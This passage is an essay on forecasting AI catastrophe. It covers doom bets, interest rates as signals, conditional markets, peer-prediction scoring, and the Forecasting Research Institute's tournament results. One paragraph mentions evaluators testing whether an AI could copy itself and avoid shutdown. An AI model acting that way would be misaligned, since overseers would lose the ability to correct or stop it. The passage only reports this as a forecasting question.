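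If positions earn full interest, the price of Yes should fall to about zero. If they earn nothing and savings pay 4%, betting against Yes beats saving only when Yes costs more than 32 cents, so the price can stay anywhere below that. People may still buy Yes to make a point, or to resell after alarming news. A 10% price on such a contract is therefore no better evidence of danger than a 1% price. Play money and leaderboard points have the same problem, because no forecaster would survive to lose them.

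A market on a catastrophe that leaves survivors may still pay. Suppose a trader thinks a disaster has an 8% chance of happening and that, if it did, there would be a 25% chance that the exchange still operated and the dollar still had value. A Yes share that pays $1 is then worth 2 cents to that trader. Money might also be unusually valuable to survivors, which would raise the figure. A reader would need to know both adjustments to recover the 8% from the price.

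### Payment in advance

The usual way to bet on the end of the world is to pay the pessimist now and have them repay the optimist if the world survives. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Caplan paid $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky promised to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI had not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

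If money now and money later are worth the same, the bet is fair when the chance of survival is 100/200, so the implied probability of doom is 50%. But 13 years separate the payments. If *r* is the yearly return above inflation that someone could earn on the money, the bet is fair at

probability of doom = 1 − (1 + *r*)¹³/2.

| Return above inflation | Probability at which the bet is fair |
|---|---|
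| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | about 0% |

If the apocalypse doesn't happen, the bet is an unsecured loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. Many people borrow on worse terms. Someone who thought the apocalypse impossible could sensibly take the money if they needed cash or had a good investment for it, but the bet would still look like a 50% forecast.

The risk of default makes the odds harder to interpret. If Caplan expected a 2% return elsewhere and thought there was a 20% chance that Yudkowsky would be unable or unwilling to pay in 2030, the bet would be fair to Caplan at a 19% probability of doom instead of 35%. The pessimist's calculation changes too, because a loan is cheaper if the borrower may never repay it. Reputation is probably enough to secure payment of a $100 bet between two public figures, but not of bets in a market among strangers. Requiring collateral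 would remove the pessimist's gain, which comes only from being able to spend the money before the end.

The bet implies that Yudkowsky put the probability above 35% and Caplan put it below, if both men treated it as a plain financial wager and faced the same 2% return. This gives only one limit on each man's probability, and that limit depends on a discount rate neither of them stated.

### Interest rates as a forecast

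Loans like this exist on a vast scale in the bond market. People who expect the world to end soon have little reason to save, since they wouldn't live to spend the money. Neither do people who expect AI to make everyone extremely rich, because an extra dollar would matter less to them later. If enough investors thought either outcome was close, they would save less and borrow more, and interest rates would rise until enough people were willing to lend.

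Economists often write the real interest rate, the rate above inflation, as

*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *θg*,

where *ρ* is people's impatience, *δ* the yearly chance of extinction, *g* the growth rate of consumption, and *θ* a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With *ρ* at 1%, *θ* at 1, growth of 1.5% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 2.5%. With growth of 30% it would be 31%.

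Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) used this reasoning in *AGI and the EMH* (the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what is known). They concluded from real rates of only about 1.5% on 30-year US government bonds that investors as a whole did not expect transformative AI within the next 30 years, whether it brought explosive growth or extinction. They used interest rates because both outcomes should push rates up, whereas the two could move share prices in different directions.

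Suppose investors think there is a chance *q* that a dollar in 30 years will be worthless to them, for either reason. Bond prices then fall by the fraction *q*, and the 30-year rate rises by −ln(1 − *q*)/30 a year. A 50% chance adds 2.3 percentage points, which would be hard to miss in 2023. A 10% chance adds only 0.35, which ordinary changes in the economy could easily hide. So the low rates were good evidence that investors did not think transformative AI was likely, but weak evidence that they gave it no serious chance.

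Interest rates are also an imperfect guide to what investors expect from AI. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs may save more, which lowers rates, and government deficits, central banks and ageing populations affect rates too. An investor who disagrees with the bond market can't easily correct it, because a bet that rates will rise is profitable only if other investors come to agree before AI arrives. The investor collects nothing if extinction comes first, and the winnings matter much less if a boom does.

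Above all, interest rates reflect what investors believe, so a shared tendency to underestimate AI would distort bond prices just as it distorts prediction market prices. Chow and colleagues' argument is stronger than a similar argument about a thinly traded contract on Manifold, because far more money is at stake and bonds pay interest. But it still depends on enough investors having thought seriously about AI.

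Real rates on 30-year US bonds later rose to roughly 2.5% in late 2025. If AI were the only reason for the rise, the formula would imply about a 26% chance that a dollar in 30 years will be worthless to investors. That estimate is almost certainly too high, because similar bonds paid more than 3% around 2000 for reasons other than AI. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at shorter periods around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term rates typically fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks, the opposite of what the theory predicts if each release made transformative AI seem more likely.

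AI share prices have moved much more. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, was worth about $400 billion in early 2023 and passed $5 trillion in October 2025. Sarma and colleagues count capital investment in AI among the more informative inputs to forecasts, because investors lose money when they are wrong. But these investors are betting on something narrower than transformative AI. A company's shares can rise sharply because people expect it to sell many chips over the next few years, even if their expectations for 2050 haven't changed.

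For the stock market as a whole, even the direction prices would move is unclear. In a simple formula, the value of shares is this year's dividends divided by *r* − *g*. If *θ* is 1, faster growth raises *r* and *g* equally, so the ratio of value to dividends stays the same. Extinction risk raises only *r*, so if *r* − *g* is 3%, adding a 2% yearly risk of extinction lowers the value of shares from 33 to 20 times their dividends. Rising AI shares are therefore poor evidence about explosive growth or catastrophe, though they are good evidence that investors expect large profits.

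### Contracts that depend on a policy

Forecasts of catastrophe are most useful to people who could do something about it. But as Sarma and colleagues observe, officials learn little from a 20% chance of an event about whether a given action would change that chance. Conditional contracts are meant to provide this information. One contract might pay $1 if a serious AI accident happens before 2035, on condition that the US government pauses the development of the most advanced AI before 2029. If there is no pause, traders get their money back. A second contract applies only if there is no pause, and comparing the two prices seems to show how a pause would change the risk of an accident.

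The comparison can lead to the wrong conclusion, because governments are more likely to order a pause when AI already looks dangerous. The numbers below are invented.

| | Alarming AI | Calm AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this situation | 30% | 70% |
| Chance of a pause | 80% | 10% |
| Chance of an accident without a pause | 30% | 4% |
| Chance of an accident with a pause | 20% | 2% |

A pause lowers the risk in both situations. But the alarming situation accounts for 77% of the cases with a pause and 9% of the cases without one. Perfectly informed traders would therefore price an accident at 16% if there is a pause and at 6% if there isn't. An official who read the difference as the effect of the pause would conclude that it adds ten percentage points of risk, when it would remove 4.4 points on average.

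*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) gives an example from elections. If a bad economy makes voters turn to the Democrats and then continues, the economy will tend to be bad after Democratic wins, even if the Democrats did nothing to cause it. Adding traders or money doesn't help, because the prices correctly estimate what will follow each outcome, which may differ from what the outcome causes. The two prices would differ by the correct 4.4 points if officials decided on the pause by lottery, but no government is likely to do that.

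Conditional contracts also increase the cost of waiting. Suppose a trader thinks a contract priced at 16 cents is worth 20. They expect to gain 25% if the pause happens and to get their stake back if it doesn't. In the example, the pause happens only 31% of the time, so their average gain is 7.8%, less than the 8.2% they would earn from two years in a savings account at 4%. That may be one reason such contracts are rare. Asterisk reports that even Metaculus, where nobody stakes money, has seen little use of its conditional forecasts and faced serious technical obstacles in getting people to make them.

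AI forecasters may be more useful here than markets, because they have no bets to refund and can answer far more questions. Alexander suggests asking for separate forecasts under every combination of conditions, such as the state of the economy and whether the country is at war. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people but not for a computer. In the pause example, a forecaster who gave separate answers for alarming and calm AI would find the correct effect in each case. This works only if the list of conditions includes whatever drives the decision.

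How well AI systems do this is still uncertain. The systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before Alexander's article. Nobody can check a causal forecast in the real world, where a government either pauses or doesn't, so the institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and measure how much the outcome changes.

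## Forecasts of AI risk scored without an outcome

Nobody can be paid for correctly forecasting human extinction, and most people who forecast the year 2100 will not live to see their score. Organisers can still encourage careful answers to such questions by paying people according to how their answers compare with other people's. Under this kind of payment, honesty is the best strategy only for someone who expects the others to be honest too. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviewed more than 25 such methods and found the evidence too weak to recommend any of them yet. It also advises organisers to score against the outcome whenever they can.

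### Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum. An organiser asks each person what they think and what share of the group will give each answer, then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted:

information score = ln(share who gave the answer / average predicted share).

The average here is a geometric mean. A second score rewards people for predicting the shares accurately.

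Suppose an organiser asks 100 people whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. Everyone knows that either 60% or 20% of people would say Yes, and at first thinks the two equally likely. Each person then treats their own view as evidence about everyone else's. By Bayes' rule, people who lean toward Yes put the chance of the 60% case at 75% and predict that 50% will say Yes, while people who lean toward No predict that 33% will.

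If opinion is worried, 60% of people say Yes and the average prediction of that share was about 43%, so a Yes answer scores ln(0.60/0.43), or about 0.34, and a No answer scores −0.34. If opinion is calm, Yes scores −0.59 and No scores 0.24. Nobody knows beforehand which case holds, so each person weights the scores by the probability they assign to each case.

| What the person thinks | Expected score for answering Yes | Expected score for answering No |
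|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.11 | −0.19 |
| No | −0.28 | 0.05 |

Both kinds of people score best by answering honestly. However, the score doesn't depend on whether a catastrophe will happen, so it can be used to elicit beliefs but not to check their accuracy.

Prelec suggested that organisers leave out the formula and assure people that honesty pays. Most experiments on the serum have therefore tested the assurance, which Lehmann calls the "intimidation method". The assurance makes people more candid. In one experiment, people asked how much of their earnings they would donate said 77%, while people who actually donated gave 44%. A third group, which heard the assurance, said 47%.

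The serum has a poorer record with long-range forecasts. Lehmann describes a survey of experts on future energy prices in which forecasts that Australian oil prices would rise by 11% to 25%, or by 51% or more, earned high scores, while a forecast of 26% to 50% earned a negative score. These scores can't reflect accuracy, because the middle forecast can't be less accurate than both of its neighbours.

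### Predicting the other group

Reciprocal scoring, a simpler method, divides forecasters into groups that can't communicate and rewards each person for coming close to the other group's median (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, *Reciprocal Scoring*, 2021). Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* (2021) explains that if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on.

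Forecasters rewarded for matching each other can agree on an answer other than the most accurate one, as Karger and colleagues acknowledge. In their example, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. They can answer 0 with no work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they could win with any of these figures. But if everyone knows that at least one forecaster always does the modelling, and that anyone who does it will reach the same figure, the others have to do it too to win.

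The first experiment, in June 2021, tested the method on questions whose outcomes could be checked. The 1,284 participants forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID cases in India, the price of oil and the temperature in New York. The researchers promised one group $100 prizes for the best Brier scores and another group the same prizes for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters. They told a third group that its forecasts would not be scored.

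| Group | Median error (lower is better) | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|
| No scoring | −0.34 | 37 minutes |
| Scored against outcomes | −0.53 | 41 minutes |
| Scored against superforecasters | −0.52 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | 135 minutes |

Errors are measured in standard deviations from the unscored group's mean. Reciprocal scoring did as well as scoring against outcomes (*p* = 0.40), and both did better than no scoring. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of forecasts, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse (*p* = 0.03).

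This is good evidence that people work harder when they expect to be compared with skilled forecasters. It is weaker evidence for the method itself because, as Lehmann notes, the participants were predicting superforecasters rather than a group like their own. They had good reason to expect the superforecasters to be close to the truth, and the superforecasters were competing for prizes based on real outcomes. The questions also resolved within weeks, so the superforecasters had plenty of experience with similar ones.

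People who score one another can also learn to cheat. Lehmann describes an online experiment with a related method, in which players earned more when their reports matched in certain ways. Over repeated rounds, they learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more, while people paid a flat fee were more honest. The task required no effort, which favoured the flat fee.

### The last report as the outcome

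Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, apply the idea to a market. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and replace the current one, as in Hanson's market scoring rule. After each forecast the market closes with a small fixed probability, and the last forecast then takes the place of the outcome. If a trader moves the forecast from *q*₀ to *q*, and the last forecast is *r*, the trader receives

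*b* × [*r* ln(*q*/*q*₀) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*₀))].

Hanson's rule would make this payment on average if the event had probability *r*. A share pays *r* dollars when the market closes, whereas an ordinary contract would pay $1 or nothing.

The last few traders get a flat fee. Without it, a trader who expected the market to close soon could gain by misleading the next one. Earlier traders have less influence because several later traders will add their own information. To average 20 scored traders and ten on the flat fee, the organiser would set a one-in-30 chance of closing after each trade. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium under these rules, so no trader gains by lying if the others are honest. If everybody repeats the opening forecast, no scored trader earns anything.

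The proof assumes that traders start from the same prior beliefs and that their pieces of information are independent given the true answer. Suppose a market opens at 50% and ten traders each read an article that favours Yes by three to two. If they read ten separate articles, the forecast should end at 98%. If they all read the same article, it should end at 60%, but traders who mistake one another's forecasts for new evidence will still push it to 98%. Because traders are scored against the last forecast, everyone who contributed to the error makes money.

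Few experiments have tested self-resolving markets. Lehmann describes one in which people estimated the share of black balls in an urn, and a self-resolving market was as accurate as an ordinary one. Few participants passed the comprehension check, so they may not have understood how the two markets differed. In a smaller study with 78 people, self-resolving markets did slightly worse than an ordinary market. Srinivasan and colleagues call empirical tests the most important next step.

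Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, object that a last forecast is still only a belief about other beliefs. They propose that traders also submit evidence and that the market resolve after collecting a set number of items, with better-supported answers more likely to win. This suits questions such as which AI model is best at a task, where each item can be a test problem. It would be much harder to use for extinction, because traders would first have to agree on what counts as evidence.

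### When the peers share the bias

In the earlier example, nine of the ten forecasters believe 30% when the right probability is 60%. If reciprocal scoring pairs them with a second group of ten just like them, the median they have to predict is 30%. The unbiased forecaster loses 0.09 by reporting 60% and nothing by reporting 30%. Scoring against outcomes would have favoured reporting 60%, with an expected loss of 0.24, compared with 0.33 for reporting 30%. An organiser who gives more weight to people with better reciprocal scores will give the least weight to the one accurate forecaster if that person reports 60%.

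In a self-resolving market with *b* at $100, a trader who moves the forecast from 33% to 60% earns about $15 if the last trader also says 60%, but loses about $18 if the last trader says 30%.

Karger and colleagues discuss a forecaster who expects the others to be biased and so reports a forecast that differs from their own belief. They propose recruiting people with strong records, since a forecaster gains little by assuming that well-calibrated people are wrong. This is reasonable for elections and oil prices but less reassuring for AI, because superforecasters in the persuasion tournament gave an average probability of only 9.7% to the four AI outcomes that occurred.

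They also consider a forecaster with private information, such as an article in a language that few people read. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%, so the forecaster should use the information. Large teams therefore give forecasters a reason to use what they know, but they do not remove a shared bias. If everybody finds the article and misreads it in the same way, a larger team only makes the wrong median more predictable.

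The formal model assumes that each forecaster's information is right on average, which rules out a shared bias, but it can still show what a shared bias would do. Forecasters in the model care about both being right and winning the prize. Their best report is a weighted average of their own estimate and the figure they expect from others, and the second figure gets more weight the more they care about the prize. If the prize matters three times as much as being right, an unbiased forecaster who estimates 60% and expects 30% from the others reports a quarter of 60% plus three quarters of 30%, or 37.5%. Bigger prizes encourage more research, but they also pull the unbiased forecaster further toward the shared error.

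Their second experiment may contain a real example. In August 2020, two separate teams of forecasters with excellent records estimated how many American lives each of 13 COVID policies or bundles of policies would save. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for lives saved in 2020. But their combined median forecast of total deaths for 2020 was 280,000, and about 379,000 people died. For 2021 they forecast 110,000 deaths, and about 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The 2020 result was close to the 75th percentile of their forecasts, so that miss could be chance, and the two years aren't independent tests because they belong to one pandemic. Still, the experiment shows that two teams can agree closely on policies when their forecasts of the death toll are far too low.

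People do not always know what their peers think, either. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about computers with subjective experience, paid participants partly for predicting their own group's median answer on timing. AI research and policy experts predicted a median of 32% on average, but the actual median was 50%. If the survey had paid them for giving forecasts that matched the group's, many would have had a reason to answer well below what they believed.

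The truth serum can do better than reciprocal scoring here. Suppose 90 of 100 people wrongly answer No and expect 95% of the group to agree with them, while the ten who answer Yes correctly expect 10% to say Yes. Yes is then nearly twice as common as predicted, so it scores 0.62, and No scores −0.05. But if the 90 overestimate the minority and expect 15% to say Yes, the ten correct people score −0.36. The method also rewards a wrong minority that is larger than predicted.

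Prelec and colleagues turned this into a way of combining answers that picks the one more popular than people predicted. It beat majority voting in their own tests, but Lehmann reports that later studies found little or no improvement. If everyone shares the bias, no answer is more popular than predicted, so the method has no answer to pick.

### Mistaking a peer forecast for a probability

Readers can also misunderstand honest answers about peers. Some misread the expert panel's 23% for a "rapid" AI scenario, which was a forecast of how the panel itself would vote in December 2030. One reader objected that the figure could at most be the chance that this scenario would match events best, and then suspected that it was not a probability at all. The Forecasting Research Institute then corrected its report, apparently after talking to a second reader, who later published an explanation of the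 error.

A probability cannot be derived from such answers. An expert who is sure that 23 of every 100 members will choose the rapid scenario should answer 23%, but so should one who sees a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that no one will. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote does not mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

### The tournament's risk estimates

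The 2022 persuasion tournament used reciprocal scoring for questions about years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the medians below. A catastrophe means more than 10% of humanity dying within five years, and extinction includes any fall in the population below 5,000. The last two columns cover the 20% of each group who best predicted their peers' forecasts.

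| AI causes | Superforecasters (88) | AI experts (about 30) | Best fifth of superforecasters (16) | Best fifth of AI experts (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.001% | 0.03% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 0.46% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 1.82% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 0.0003% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 0.002% | 0.08% |
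| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 0.088% | 0.24% |

The experts' median forecasts for 2100 were a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction from all causes, compared with 9% and 1% for the superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, few participants, even among the most active, changed their minds during the four-month tournament, although it offered prizes for persuading others.

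In comments on the announcement, some participants blamed the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies and reading notes that others had written in a hurry. A commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out, so those who stayed may have been unusually committed to their views. According to a passage that another commenter quoted from the tournament's report, about 42% of the experts but only 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup.

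Superforecasters and experts may disagree partly because they expect AI to progress at different speeds. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, or 1% if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. The experts' estimates were 2% and 6%. If superforecasters underestimate the speed of progress, as their short-term record suggests, their estimate should rise. Even if they assumed artificial general intelligence by 2070, it would be a sixth of the experts', so most of the disagreement is about what such AI would do.

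The answer format may matter even more. Members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the researchers asked for odds, such as one in a million, than when they asked for a percentage. A member of the institute's staff, commenting personally, expected a smaller effect on tournament participants, who know more about probability and had mostly thought about the subject before, but the tournament did not test this. Reciprocal scoring would not reveal an error caused by the format, because two groups that answer in the same format will tend to agree whichever format the organisers choose.

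### Whether good peer predictors deserve more weight

In both groups, participants who were better at predicting the others gave lower estimates of risk. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Tetlock and two colleagues had argued for testing forecasters on how well they predict one another's judgments, because feedback about accuracy on existential risk comes slowly. If people who predict their peers well also predict events well, the lower estimates deserve more weight. Hadshar calls this link plausible but says there is too little evidence to establish it for long-range forecasts.

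There are several other explanations. Superforecasters were better than experts at predicting superforecasters' forecasts, but no better at predicting experts' forecasts. They are a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so they may know one another's habits. The best fifth of the AI experts is only five people.

The scoring may also favour low estimates. Suppose the true median is 0.4%, and one participant believes 0.016% while another believes 10%, each a factor of 25 from the median. Both assume that other people think somewhat as they do, and each guesses a median halfway, in ratio terms, between their own view and the true one. The first guesses 0.08% and misses by 0.32 percentage points, and the second guesses 2% and misses by 1.6 points. Under the squared-distance prize that Karger and colleagues used for the COVID forecasts, the second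 participant's penalty is 25 times larger. Low estimates could therefore correlate with good peer scores even if neither kind of participant knew more about AI.

The tournament's resolved AI questions are the only direct check so far. On those questions, experts gave more than twice as much probability to what happened as superforecasters did, although superforecasters had better peer scores overall. The four questions are linked and cover only benchmarks and a mathematics contest, so they are weak evidence about extinction risk, but they are a reason not to assume that good peer predictors are also better at forecasting AI.

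### Looking for a question that would settle it

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller study with 11 AI experts who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. For eight weeks, the participants read, wrote and talked by video, and looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

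From the start to the end, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate caused little of even this small change. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention that politicians and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

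Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. Both expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% for the worried group and 90% for the sceptics. They disagreed about what would follow. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The two groups gave similar chances, 40% and 30% respectively, to a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction and a collapse in human well-being.

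One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by 2030 that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A Yes would worry the sceptics, who wanted demonstrations more than theoretical arguments, and a No would reassure the other side. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair by roughly 5%, from 22.7 points to about 21.5.

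The arithmetic makes large effects unlikely, so this result doesn't necessarily reflect a failure to find good questions. In the institute's illustration, a worried person who puts the risk at 25% thinks some event has a 20% chance. They will move to 6.2% if it happens and 29.7% if it doesn't. The average of these, weighted by their chances, is 25%, as it must be for anyone who reasons consistently. So if both sides give an event the same chance, and the worried person stays more worried either way, the expected gap afterwards equals the gap now. An event can narrow the gap on average only if the two sides disagree about how likely it is. The institute similarly argues that if a decisive question had existed, the two groups would probably already have disagreed less.

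Another highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. The institute thinks this is most likely because a change of mind among trusted people would signal important news. Relying on peers in this way is sensible if they form their views independently, but if each is waiting for the others, a shared error could last a long time.

Most of the study's questions resolve in 2030, so the main test is about four years away. The results will show which side forecast the 2020s better. The institute leaves open how much that should increase trust in either side's estimate for 2100.
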